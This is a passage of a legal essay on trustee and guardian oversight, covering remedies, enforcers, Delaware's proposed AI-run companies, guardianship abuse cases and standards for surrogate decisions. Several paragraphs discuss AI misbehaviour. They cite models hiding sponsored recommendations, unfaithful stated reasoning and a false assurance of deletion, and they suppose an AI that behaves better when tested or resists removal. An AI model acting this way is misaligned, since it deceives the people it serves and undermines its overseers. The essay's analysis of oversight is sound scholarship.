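When a trustee has broken her duties, a court can surcharge her, which means making her repay the loss. It can also order disgorgement, which means she gives up her profit even if the trust lost nothing, as happened to the trustee who took the market lease for himself. Kelly argues in *Remedies for Breach of Fiduciary Duties* that beneficiaries should be able to choose between the two, because together they remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a trustee takes a secret £40,000 commission for placing the trust's insurance with a firm that overcharges the trust by £10,000. If she only had to repay the loss, she would keep £30,000, so disgorgement is needed to deter her. If the commission were £10,000 and the overcharge £40,000, a surcharge would deter her.

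The arithmetic assumes that someone always finds out. Let *G* be the trustee's gain and *p* the chance of discovery. If giving up *G* is the only consequence, her expected profit from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G*, which is above zero unless discovery is certain. To remove the temptation, discovery must also cost her an extra amount *S*, where

*S* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the chance of discovery is one in four, deterring a trustee from taking the £40,000 commission requires a penalty of £120,000 on top of repayment. Lost fees, legal costs and a ruined career might come to that much, and some American courts add punitive damages for an egregious breach. If the chance is one in a hundred, the extra penalty must be £3.96 million. That is more than most trustees own, so heavier penalties can make up for weak monitoring only up to the limit of what a trustee has to lose.

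Courts can also remove a trustee. Under section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code, the grounds include a serious breach, unfitness and a persistent failure to run the trust effectively. If all the main beneficiaries ask, a court may remove the trustee without finding fault, provided that removal serves the beneficiaries best, fits the trust's material purposes and a suitable successor is available. Removal can protect the fund from further losses even when the trustee has no money to repay past ones.

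### Enforcers for dogs, charities and the unborn

Ann Cracherode left the residue of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he approved. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804) the court held that the trust failed because its purposes were too vague to count as charitable and no beneficiary was entitled to the money. Sir William Grant stated what lawyers call the beneficiary principle: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance."

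Judges soon made exceptions. In 1842 an English court upheld a gift of £50 a year to keep a dead man's favourite black mare. The executor could keep whatever the mare did not need, so he had a reason to underfeed her. But the people entitled to the rest of the estate could go to court if he neglected her, and they had a financial reason to check on her.

American statutes now provide for an enforcer. Under section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code, the terms of a trust for an animal can name a person to enforce it. If they name nobody, a court can appoint someone, and anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare may ask it to. Section 409 has similar rules for non-charitable trusts with no definite beneficiary, such as a trust for the upkeep of a grave, but limits these trusts to twenty-one years.

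*Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) argues that the beneficiary principle was always a way to secure enforcement, not a unified theory of human flourishing. It ensured that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. Crawford sees purpose trusts as a response to the principle's limits. The law now allows them for animals and frozen human remains, and most likely for the perpetual upkeep of an AI companion, where the trustee looks after the AI.

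Grant's words support her. But enforcement cannot be the only concern, because section 409 ends a trust after twenty-one years even if its enforcer is diligent, which suggests that lawmakers also dislike tying up property. Besides enforcers, Crawford wants to reclassify and rename purpose trusts, put stricter duties and more oversight on their trustees, and limit how long the trusts last and how much they hold. She worries that such trusts push aside people with rights and concentrate discretion in the trustee. A town that gave its pension AI the purpose of "sound pensions" and a single official enforcer could do this to its own members, who would lose the power to complain for themselves.

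Other beneficiaries have rights that they cannot exercise themselves. A court can appoint a representative for a child, an adult who lacks capacity, or someone who is unborn or missing. A representative for the grandson's nine-year-old cousin, for example, could read the accounts and sue on her behalf. Courts supervise guardians more directly than trustees. Settlors can also appoint a trust protector, a person other than the trustee who has powers over the trust, which might include vetoing a sale or replacing the trustee. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act (2017), which some states have adopted, someone with such powers generally owes the same fiduciary duties as a trustee would. This is sensible, but someone must then hold the protector to those duties.

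### How well public enforcement works

Charities serve the public or a large part of it, so the attorney general, the government's chief legal officer, usually enforces their trusts. American states assign few staff to this work. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) counted about 355 full-time posts in the state offices it surveyed, in a country with more than a million charities. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time post.

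*Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* attributes failed oversight to strict rules about who may sue, combined with agency costs that are almost impossible to overcome. It proposes that charities or their founders hire independent monitors with the power to take a charity to court, and it rejects the usual remedy of letting more people sue. Hiring monitors would add to the people overseeing charities, but a monitor whose fee depends on the charity's goodwill might be slow to sue it.

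A powerful enforcer can also do harm. In July 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust, which supports a school for needy children, announced a plan to sell their controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees abandoned the sale. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, compared Hershey's share price with the price predicted from movements in the wider market. Relative to that prediction, the announcement raised the share price by more than 25 per cent, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 per cent. They concluded that the attorney general had hurt the children he was supposed to represent.

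Share prices do not show what Milton Hershey's trust was for, since a founder might care about a town as well as a portfolio. In *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, Tritt objects that Sitkoff's general approach directs trust law towards maximising wealth and assumes that trustees' interests conflict with those of the people they serve. Even so, the attorney general had to please voters who were not the trust's beneficiaries, and an elected official supervising a pension AI could be in the same position.

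### What an enforcer could check in an AI

The enforcer of a dog's trust does not need to know veterinary science. She can visit, see whether the dog is thin or has sores, and ask a second vet if she is unsure. So an enforcer does not always have to understand how a trustee makes decisions, if she can reliably tell whether the decisions are good.

Some tests of this kind would work on an AI trustee. An enforcer could check whether the pension AI favours its developer's customers by running copies of it on the same investment decision, changing only whether the company under consideration buys from the developer. If the decision changes, she has evidence of disloyalty without having to understand the AI's strategy. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, report a similar test by Wu and colleagues, in which most of the 23 language models studied recommended sponsored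 products to shoppers over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship.

Nobody can rerun a human trustee's decisions in this way, so an AI's loyalty may be easier to check than a person's. The test could still give a misleading result if the AI recognised it and behaved better than usual.

Asking the AI to account for itself is less promising. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's written reasoning left out features that had influenced its answer, such as the position of the correct option in the examples it had seen. In another case, an AI assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had removed them only from a stored file and they were still in the text of the current session. The AI apparently could not tell these two kinds of memory apart, whereas a human trustee who gave the same assurance might be lying. An enforcer should therefore get her records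 from banks, exchanges and independent logs, and check the AI's own explanation against them.

Prudence is the hardest duty to test. A court judges a human adviser against what competent advisers do, and Cheong and colleagues note that AI has no such baseline. Benchmarks rank models but do not establish what counts as acceptable care in a particular job. Investment returns are no better a guide than the unsold house. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes collects steady premiums and looks well run for years, until it loses everything in a crash. The pension members need to know about that risk beforehand. If no human can find it in the strategy, an enforcer appointed for the members would have the right to sue but could not identify a breach.

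### Whether liability can discipline an AI

Kolt found it unclear how penalties would work on an AI, even if the enforcer found a breach. Cheong and colleagues argue that making an AI liable would not make it safer, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Training, safety rules and instructions from several companies govern what it does instead.

If engineers could build an AI that valued its budget or its continued operation, it might respond to the threat of a fine or removal. But it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes and resist dismissal, the same kind of self-interest that makes human trustees dangerous. Deterrence is useful with people because they already have interests of their own. It would be odd to give a machine such interests so that courts could threaten them.

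Removing a bad AI trustee still stops the losses, whether or not the AI minds being removed, as long as someone has the power to switch it off. Finding a successor is harder than with a human trustee, because another copy of the same model would have the same fault, and a different model from the same developer may share it.

Current law does not cover these questions, because an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be a defendant. Adrian McCullagh argues that, for the same reason, an AI cannot hold property or act as a trustee (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). A legislature could change that by creating a legal entity for AI to run, and Delaware is considering doing so.

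### Delaware's proposed AI companies

Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI would manage. An AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would have a single owner, called its member, who could be an individual or a Delaware business. AICs would operate only within a supervised thirty-month trial.

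John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, argue for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that AI will do business anyway, and that a legal entity gives victims a "defined target" for damages. Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the trial and that Nay founded the firm building it.

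The draft addresses several difficulties of suing an AI. The AI must record every action. Courts would presume that it knows any fact it holds or can derive, and that it intended whatever consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. With these presumptions, a claimant would not have to prove the state of mind that Millett's test of dishonesty requires. But the presumption about intention suits ordinary business better than a strategy nobody understands, because an ordinary person could not foresee its consequences.

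Compensating victims is a harder problem. The member must give the AIC enough capital, including at least the minimum set by the secretary of state. A member that does so is generally not liable for what the AI does, unless the member used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it work outside its stated purpose. The principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the bill aims to give owners this protection. Suppose an AIC with $2 million loses $50 million of other people's money through an honest but terrible strategy. The victims could sue, but they could recover at most $2 million from the company.

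They might get more, because the draft also requires the member to keep adding capital so that the company's assets exceed its debts, and lets creditors enforce that duty. A $50 million judgment is a debt, so the duty, read literally, could undo much of the protection that the draft gives the member. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the two.

The draft's fiduciary duties would not help customers much either. The member owes loyalty and care to the AIC, so these duties protect the company from its owner. Customers are more like people who trade with a trustee than like beneficiaries. They receive an address for complaints, access to the Court of Chancery (Delaware's specialist business court) and a warning that they are dealing with a temporary test.

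Officials would do much of the monitoring. The secretary of state could inspect records and order an AIC to close, and applicants would have to swear that they can shut their AI down. An owner could appeal against closure only to a committee that the secretary chairs. Under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover the records that officials collect, so the public would see little. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, raises this as a concern about accountability. Journalists and rival firms are sometimes the first to notice a problem, but they could not use the law to request these records.

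On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that the plan was still a draft bill that nobody had introduced in Delaware's legislature. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor on 26 October to ask for documents about the plan.

### Putting the duties on companies

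Legislators could hold a company responsible instead of giving the AI duties of its own. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would choose the deployer, the business that offers the AI to the people who rely on it. Whether the deployer owes fiduciary duties would depend on how it marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself, and how people used it. A firm that sold the town an "AI pension trustee" would owe the members loyalty, care and confidentiality within that job. It could not take secret commissions or use standard terms of service to escape its duties. This last requirement is stricter than the rule in *Armitage*, where a clause in the trust protected the trustees from liability for carelessness.

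Marks thinks courts could begin imposing fiduciary duties without new legislation. There is some precedent in *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), which Sitkoff describes. An American court imposed fiduciary duties on an investment adviser, although advisers do not automatically owe them. The adviser had presented himself as expert and trustworthy, and his client could not monitor how he used his expertise. The pension members could say the same of the firm that sold them the AI.

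A deployer can pay damages, lose customers and dismiss its managers, so the threat of liability gives it a reason to test the AI before it harms the members. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, also makes the deployer responsible. In its example, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI to pitch novels to publishers. The AI cannot be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must answer personally to the novelist and put her interests first. LitAI must therefore be the agent and take full responsibility for what the AI does.

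A deployer may understand the AI no better than its customers do. The developer trained the model and can change it, while the deployer may only have written instructions for it. There are reasons to put duties on developers too, but developers cannot owe each user undivided loyalty. Cheong and colleagues warn that an AI which ignored its developer's safety rules to serve one user could become a "henchman". A narrower duty, such as a ban on training an AI to secretly favour the developer's business partners, would avoid this.

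When several companies have shaped an AI, each can blame the others, and the injured person rarely has the evidence to show who is at fault. Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing the duties among the companies by statute, much as American law coordinates the responsibilities of investment advisers, brokers and the custodians who hold the assets. After a loss, courts could require whoever controls the records to prove that they were not at fault. For some kinds of harm, courts could impose strict liability, under which a company pays without proof of fault. McCullagh also sees a case for strict liability or compulsory insurance when a criminal hijacks an AI, because the crime may break the legal link between the developer's conduct and the loss. An insurer would then have its own reason to inspect the system.

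Strict liability works well for a hacked account or a stolen fund, where the loss itself shows that something went wrong. It works much less well for investment, because even a prudent trustee loses money in a bad year. If the developer had to cover every fall in the pension fund, it would probably withdraw the AI or keep the whole fund in cash. If it had to pay only for imprudent losses, the members would still need someone who could tell an imprudent strategy from an unlucky one.

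## How guardianship takes decisions away from a person

A bad trustee can lose a beneficiary's money, but a bad guardian can also put the ward in the wrong nursing home and keep her friends away. Before appointing a guardian, a court must therefore find that the person cannot make certain decisions herself. Two statutes set out how judges should decide: the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act of 2017, which the Uniform Law Commission drafted as a model for American states, and the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales.

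Many states still use older rules, so the uniform act describes what reformers want more than what most American courts do. Kansas adopted a version that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025).

### From petition to hearing

Suppose an 81-year-old retired bus driver has twice left the gas on and has sent $9,000 to a caller who says he works for her bank. Her son wants authority over where she lives and how she spends her money. Under the uniform act, he would need to become her guardian to decide where she lives and her conservator to control her spending. The two procedures are much alike.

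The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), a bill that copies the uniform act, shows the steps. A son seeking guardianship of his mother files a petition saying what she needs, which milder solutions he has tried or considered, and why they are not enough. If he wants to limit her contact with anyone, he must name that person. She must receive the petition in person, with a notice in plain language and large type, and she cannot waive this right.

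The court then appoints an examiner, who interviews her in person, visits her home and speaks to her doctors. The examiner's report lists the everyday tasks she can manage already, those she could manage with help, and those she cannot manage. The judge must order a professional evaluation if she asks for one or if he doesn't know enough about her abilities. She may refuse to take part in the evaluation, which is done by a doctor, psychologist or social worker with no stake in the outcome. The evaluation has to describe what she can and cannot do, so a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease alone would not settle the case.

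A lawyer for the person facing guardianship must argue for what she wants, even if he thinks a guardian would be good for her. Under the Hawaii bill, the court appoints a lawyer if she requests one, if the examiner recommends it, or if the judge thinks she needs one. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* urges states to choose the act's other option, which provides a lawyer for every adult who has none. That seems right, since a confused or frightened person may not know to ask.

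The hearing normally cannot go ahead without the person who would be placed under guardianship. She can call witnesses, question the examiner and demand a jury. The court can appoint a guardian only if there is clear and convincing evidence of two things. The first is that she cannot look after her essential health, safety or care because, even with help, she is unable to take in and evaluate information or unable to make or communicate decisions. The second is that nothing less restrictive would meet her needs.

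A judge can appoint an emergency guardian for up to sixty days and extend the appointment once. If the person would be substantially harmed before a hearing could take place, the judge can appoint the guardian without telling them first, but must notify them within forty-eight hours and hold a hearing within five days.

### The least restrictive alternative

A full guardianship gives the guardian every power the act allows, while a limited guardianship gives only the powers that the order lists. The judge may not grant a full guardianship if a limited one would be enough, and may not appoint a guardian at all if a milder measure would work. Lawyers call this the rule of the least restrictive alternative.

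For the bus driver, a gas shut-off valve and a daily visit from a carer might deal with the risk of fire. Her bank could delay large transfers until someone has spoken to her. If her house has to be sold and she cannot understand the sale, the court can authorise that one transaction without giving anyone power over her after it is complete. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) gives the sale of a house as an example of such a single-issue order.

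The rule also protects rights that have little to do with her safety. Under the Hawaii bill, she keeps the right to vote unless the judge finds that she cannot communicate, even with support, a specific wish to vote. The Center for American Progress reports that in many states, people under guardianship lose that right automatically or at the discretion of a judge or guardian.

### The English test of capacity

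English law asks whether a person can make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act, someone is unable to make a decision if he cannot do one or more of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in the process of deciding
- communicate the decision, by talking, signing or any other means

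A person passes the first part of the capacity test if he can understand the relevant information when it is explained in a way that suits him, perhaps in simple words or pictures. That information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice, and of not choosing. Mental Health Law Online's *MCA s3 text* reproduces a further subsection, under which remembering the information only briefly does not by itself make him unable to decide. An inability to decide must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

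The test applies to one decision at a time, so the bus driver might be able to choose her lunch, visitors and doctor but not to judge an offer for her house. The Court of Protection, which hears these cases, can make that decision for her. Under the Act, this is preferable to appointing a deputy, the English equivalent of a guardian, and any deputy's powers must be as narrow and short-lived as is practicable. English judges decide capacity on the balance of probabilities, meaning whichever answer is more likely, which is a lower standard of proof than the American act requires.

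Section 1 of the Act presumes that an adult has capacity until someone proves otherwise, and forbids treating people as incapable merely because they make an unwise decision. In *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), a 50-year-old woman refused dialysis after a suicide attempt damaged her kidneys, though her doctors thought treatment would probably save her. Psychiatrists told the court that she could not weigh her chances of recovery. Mr Justice MacDonald found that she had weighed them but given them less importance than her dread of growing old without the glamorous life she valued. He accepted that many people would find the decision unreasonable, but ruled that the hospital had not proved she lacked capacity, and she died soon afterwards.

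The case also shows that the test is weakest at telling a person who cannot weigh a consideration from one who gives it little weight. This is much harder than checking whether someone has understood a fact or remembers it ten minutes later, both of which are fairly easy to check. An assessor who thinks the right answer is obvious may also treat disagreement as a symptom.

The test of capacity does not compare the person with someone who would decide better. Almost any accountant would manage the bus driver's savings better than she does, and would have done so when she was forty. If that were enough, most adults would need a guardian for something. So even if an AI invests much better than the town's pension members, that is not evidence that they lack capacity.

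### What a guardian must do, and how a ward gets out

Under the uniform act, a guardian has sixty days to file a plan for the ward's care, including how often he will visit, what he will charge and whether he aims to restore any of her rights. He must also report to the court within sixty days and then at least once a year. She receives copies and may object. He must involve her in decisions as far as reasonably feasible and help her regain the ability to manage for herself. He should usually make the decisions she would have made.

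A guardian cannot make some decisions on his judgment alone. Without a court order, he can keep a relative or old friend away from the woman in his care for at most seven business days, and only if he has good cause to fear that they will seriously harm her. He cannot move her permanently to a nursing home unless the move is in his plan, the court authorises it, or he gives fourteen days' notice and nobody objects.

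If the condition of a person under guardianship improves, her guardian must tell the court at once. She can also ask the court to end the guardianship without filing a formal petition. The court must hold a hearing if she sends a letter that gives the judge good reason to think the guardianship may no longer be appropriate. She has a right to choose her own lawyer. Once she presents evidence that would justify ending the guardianship if nobody rebutted it, the judge must end the guardianship unless someone proves that she still meets the conditions for having a guardian.

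This burden of proof matters because a ward has few chances to show that she can cope. If her guardian pays all her bills, she cannot build a record of paying them on time. The guardian may also have a financial reason to oppose changes to the guardianship, since she pays his fees. A summary of the uniform act from the Montana courts (2017) describes limits on what guardians can charge for opposing such changes.

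### What the courts know about their wards

Nobody knows how many Americans have guardians. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* gives national estimates of 1.5 million adults in 2011 and 1.3 million open cases in 2016, and reports that most states lack even basic counts. These figures are old, but there is no better national total. According to Business Insider, Brenda Uekert of the National Center for State Courts, who produced the 1.3 million estimate, also estimated that courts oversee at least $50 billion in adults' assets. That averages about $38,000 per case, which a contested hearing with lawyers on both sides could quickly use up.

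The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has reported on abuse by guardians several times. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) found hundreds of allegations of abuse across forty-five states and the District of Columbia over twenty years. It also examined twenty closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In twelve of these cases, courts had failed to oversee the guardian. One guardian in Missouri embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement.

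GAO's investigators also tested how four states certified professional guardians. They applied under two invented identities, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number. The fake applicants obtained certification or met the requirements in all four states. Six years later, GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) still could not establish how common abuse was, because courts could not supply reliable figures on guardians, wards or cases of abuse.

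Texas has since sent auditors to read the files. The Texas courts' *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* covers 7,590 cases. About a third of the active cases did not comply with the reporting rules, and 40 per cent lacked the annual accounts that show where the money went. The auditors also found that 474 of the wards had died. Most of the files came from twenty-two counties chosen for their poor records, so compliance is probably better in the state as a whole. Compliance in those counties had improved by an average of 11 per cent since the first audits.

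The report's abuse table lists nine concerns about wards' well-being and no fraud, and a missing account does not prove theft. But when nobody collects the accounts, a dishonest guardian is less likely to be caught, which weakens the deterrent effect of penalties, as it would for a trustee.

Computers can do some of this checking. Pennsylvania's courts have a system that alerts a judge when a guardian turns up in another court case. It has flagged hundreds of guardians, according to *The Truth About Training* by the campaigner Marian Kornicki (2026). An alert gives a judge a reason to look, but the system also flags people in ordinary landlord-tenant disputes, so Kornicki goes too far in treating the number as evidence that something is badly wrong.

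Supervision that begins after a guardian is appointed can also miss a bad reason for seeking the appointment. *The hospital called the court* (Kornicki, 2026) retells a *Chicago Tribune* investigation that counted 369 guardianship petitions filed by Chicago-area hospitals against their own patients in eighteen months. Guardianship made it easier to discharge patients to nursing homes. When a patient had money, the hospitals usually proposed one private company, which charged more than the public guardian. Some of these patients surely had nobody else, but a hospital that needs the bed is a poor judge of whether a milder measure would be enough. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires background checks, certification and independent audits for private guardians.

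### April Parks and the Norths

In 2013 a professional guardian named April Parks came to Rudy and Rennie North's door in a Las Vegas retirement community with a court order giving her control over both of them. Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker* in 2017 that Parks had obtained the emergency order without the couple's knowledge. Parks's medical evidence was two short letters, one from a physician's assistant who had seen Mrs North once. Parks moved the couple to an assisted living facility. Rudy North told the *Boulder City Review* that she sold nearly everything they owned.

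In March 2017 a grand jury indicted Parks on more than 200 felony charges. Officials said she had exploited at least 150 people, according to the Boulder City Review's *Former guardian, partners indicted*. The Associated Press' *Ex-Appointed Guardian Admits Exploiting Wards Of The Court* (2018) reports that she and two others later entered pleas equivalent to no contest to charges of overbilling and theft, which prosecutors valued at more than $550,000. A judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison.

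A total of $550,000 across 150 victims averages less than $4,000 each. A few extra hours on a bill are easy to overlook in one file. They look like fraud only when someone compares many files or asks the ward whether the visit took place. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges* blames an overburdened system and a lack of oversight. A state commission formed after the newspaper's earlier reporting recommended that every ward have a right to a lawyer.

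At her sentencing, Parks denied meaning any harm and said that "some things got ahead of us", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars*. Wards spoke more about isolation than about money. One man said he had been kept from his wife for six months, and a woman said Parks had cut her off from family and friends. These relatives and friends were also the people most likely to have noticed what Parks was doing and told a judge.

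### Britney Spears

A Los Angeles court placed the singer Britney Spears, then twenty-six, under a temporary conservatorship in February 2008, after two involuntary psychiatric hospital stays. California uses the word "conservator" both for someone who controls an adult's personal life and for someone who controls an adult's property. Spears's father, James, took charge of her personal affairs and shared control of her money with a lawyer. The court made the arrangement permanent that October.

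Spears tried to hire her own lawyer at the start of her conservatorship. The court decided that she lacked the capacity to choose one and kept the lawyer it had appointed. His fees and those of her father's lawyers came out of her money. Because the court had found that she lacked capacity, she could not hire the lawyer she needed to contest that finding.

Over the next thirteen years she released four albums, toured the world and performed in Las Vegas for four years. This work should have made the court ask repeatedly whether she still needed conservators with such wide control over her life, even though someone who can do such work may still be unable to manage a fortune. Her father's side credited the conservatorship with her recovery and with rebuilding her finances. By that reasoning, her success showed that the arrangement worked, and a relapse would have shown that she needed it,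 so it is hard to see how she could have proved that it should end.

In June 2021 Spears told the court that her conservators had forced her to work and would not let her see a doctor to have a contraceptive device removed. She said she had not known she could petition to end the conservatorship. Her father denied mistreating her. *The New York Times*, citing confidential court records, reported that she had told a court investigator in 2016 that she wanted the conservatorship to end. Under the uniform act, a message like that could have been enough to require a hearing.

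In July 2021 a judge let Britney Spears choose her own lawyer. Her conservatorship ended four months later, without a new psychiatric assessment. The lawyer was only part of the reason, because by then her father had also asked the court to end it and her fans had made the case famous.

Most wards have no fans outside the courthouse, so an ordinary person would probably find it even harder to get out. But the cases of Parks and Spears cannot show how often guardianships go wrong, because journalists and prosecutors pick cases where something is wrong. GAO likewise warned that its twenty cases do not represent guardians in general. Spears was also an unusual ward because she was young and had an income of millions. *Adult Guardianship*, published by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, states that most guardians do their job properly. That may well be right, but there is too little data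 to tell whether abuse affects one ward in ten or one in a thousand. The cases are better evidence about the safeguards, because they show how a guardian can defeat them.

Reformers have started to pay more attention to what happens after a court appoints a guardian. In October 2025 the National Guardianship Network published a model list of rights for adults who already have guardians. The network's chair, Hurme (2025), notes in *Introducing the New Bill of Rights for Adults with a Guardian* that reform since the 1980s had concentrated on the start of the process. A federal bill introduced by Senator Tammy Duckworth in March 2026 would guarantee wards a lawyer and set national standards, according to congress.wiki's *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026).

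### Article 12 and supported decision-making

A more radical criticism is that guardianship would be wrong even if every guardian were honest. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and it requires governments to give them the support they may need to exercise that capacity. The UK has ratified the convention, while the United States has only signed it.

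The UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 in General Comment No. 1 (2014). It distinguishes legal capacity, the legal power to hold rights and act on them, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. Mental capacity varies from person to person, and in the committee's view a lack of it never justifies taking legal capacity away. The committee therefore says governments must replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help, and that it is not enough to offer support while keeping guardianship as a last resort.

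On this reading, the English test is unlawful discrimination. The committee objects that assessors apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests assume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. The dialysis case gives some support to the second objection, because psychiatrists and a judge heard the same woman and disagreed about whether she was weighing the facts.

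General comments are influential but do not bind national courts, and some governments read Article 12 differently. When they ratified the convention, Australia and Canada declared that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

Under supported decision-making, the bus driver might choose her niece as a supporter. The niece would go with her to the bank, explain what a transfer does and ask why a bank employee would need her money, but the driver would still decide. Thirty-nine American states formally recognise such agreements, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel.

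Small pilots have had encouraging results. In a Massachusetts project that began in 2014, nine adults with intellectual disabilities chose supporters. The Human Services Research Institute evaluated the project and reported that supporters respected the participants' choices. It found no abuse or exploitation. A court ended one participant's guardianship in 2015. Bigby and colleagues (2017) reviewed six Australian pilots and also found that participants benefited, though the pilots were small and had trouble finding supporters for socially isolated people.

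These results are hard to extend to most wards. The participants volunteered, project staff gave them time, and they all had or could find someone to trust. Many people end up with a professional guardian because they have nobody else. None of the pilots randomly assigned similar people to support or guardianship, so they cannot show which leads to better decisions or less abuse. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013) warned that a supporter can also manipulate the person he supports, without court oversight.

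Some people cannot make a decision however much support they get. A man in a coma cannot choose between two operations, and a woman with very advanced dementia may not understand that there is a choice. The uniform act reserves guardianship for people like them by requiring that the person be unable to decide "even with" support. Freeman and colleagues (2015) argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that a complete ban on substitute decisions would also harm people in acute mental illness, who might lose their health or liberty because nobody could authorise treatment.

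The committee says that if real efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences, rather than simply on what they think is good for him. But if he is in a coma, someone else still chooses the operation, and that person's decisions still need to be checked even if she is called a supporter. Peru abolished guardianship for most disabled adults in 2018, but its law still lets a judge appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express any wishes.

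## Following wishes, substituted judgment and best interests

Someone choosing an operation for a man in a coma could follow instructions he left, work out what he meant by them, decide as he would have decided, or choose what is best for him. Agents and trustees have the same options, and so would an AI. These four standards can lead to different decisions even when the one deciding is honest and knows the facts.

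### What each standard requires

The simplest standard is to follow the person's express instructions, or what she actually said. Boeglin imagines a traveller who tells an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 race takes place there that day, and the best room left costs $1,000. An assistant that follows express instructions would book it. The assistant needs only her words and some assurance that they came from her. But it may waste her money by taking them too literally. Following instructions also doesn't protect against fraud, since the retired bus driver who sent $9,000 to a caller posing as a bank employee could have given her bank a clear instruction.

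An assistant that follows inferred intentions tries to work out what the traveller meant. If she has a ticket for the race, she probably wants to sleep near the track. If she is visiting an aunt, she would probably prefer an equally good and much cheaper hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis. The assistant needs to know her purpose and circumstances, and it can misjudge both. Boeglin gives the example of social media, where programs treat past clicks as a sign of what people want and may show weight-loss posts to a teenager with a poor body image. A dishonest representative can also claim to have inferred an intention that suits him. While the person can still answer, the remedy is to ask her, and agency law ordinarily requires an agent to do so when he should realise that an instruction has two possible meanings.

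Substituted judgment means deciding as the person would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on medical decisions for children, divides it into the factual question of what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if he had the capacity to decide, and the moral claim that others ought to make that choice for him. Inferring someone's intentions means interpreting a decision he made, whereas substituted judgment supplies one he never made. The evidence is indirect, such as his religion, what he said when his own father was dying, and how he handled earlier illnesses. He cannot correct a mistake, and a son who stands to inherit may exaggerate his father's wish not to be a burden.

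The best interests standard requires the representative to do what is good for the person, even if the person would have chosen something else. Applying it requires facts about health or money and a view about what matters in a life. Doctors can estimate how many years dialysis would give a patient, but those years mattered little to the woman in the King's College Hospital case, who dreaded growing old. The standard is easy to abuse because a representative can describe almost any decision as good for the person, and the person's objection does not prove the representative wrong.

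*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* sets out the usual order of preference for medical decisions. The surrogate, the person who decides for the patient, follows an advance directive if the patient wrote one. Otherwise she uses substituted judgment, or best interests if she knows too little about what he would have wanted. English law mixes the last two. The Mental Capacity Act makes best interests the test, but whoever applies it must consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

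### Which relation uses which standard

In Boeglin's account, the legal standard depends on the relationship between the two people. The parties to a contract must give each other's words their ordinary meaning in context, and a clear shared purpose carries great weight. Neither may override the other's instructions for the other's own good. Similar rules apply to agents, although a principal often states her goal so broadly that the agent has more room to interpret it. An agent may disregard an instruction if he reasonably believes the principal wishes him to, but not because he thinks she would be better off or because her past behaviour suggests she wants something else.

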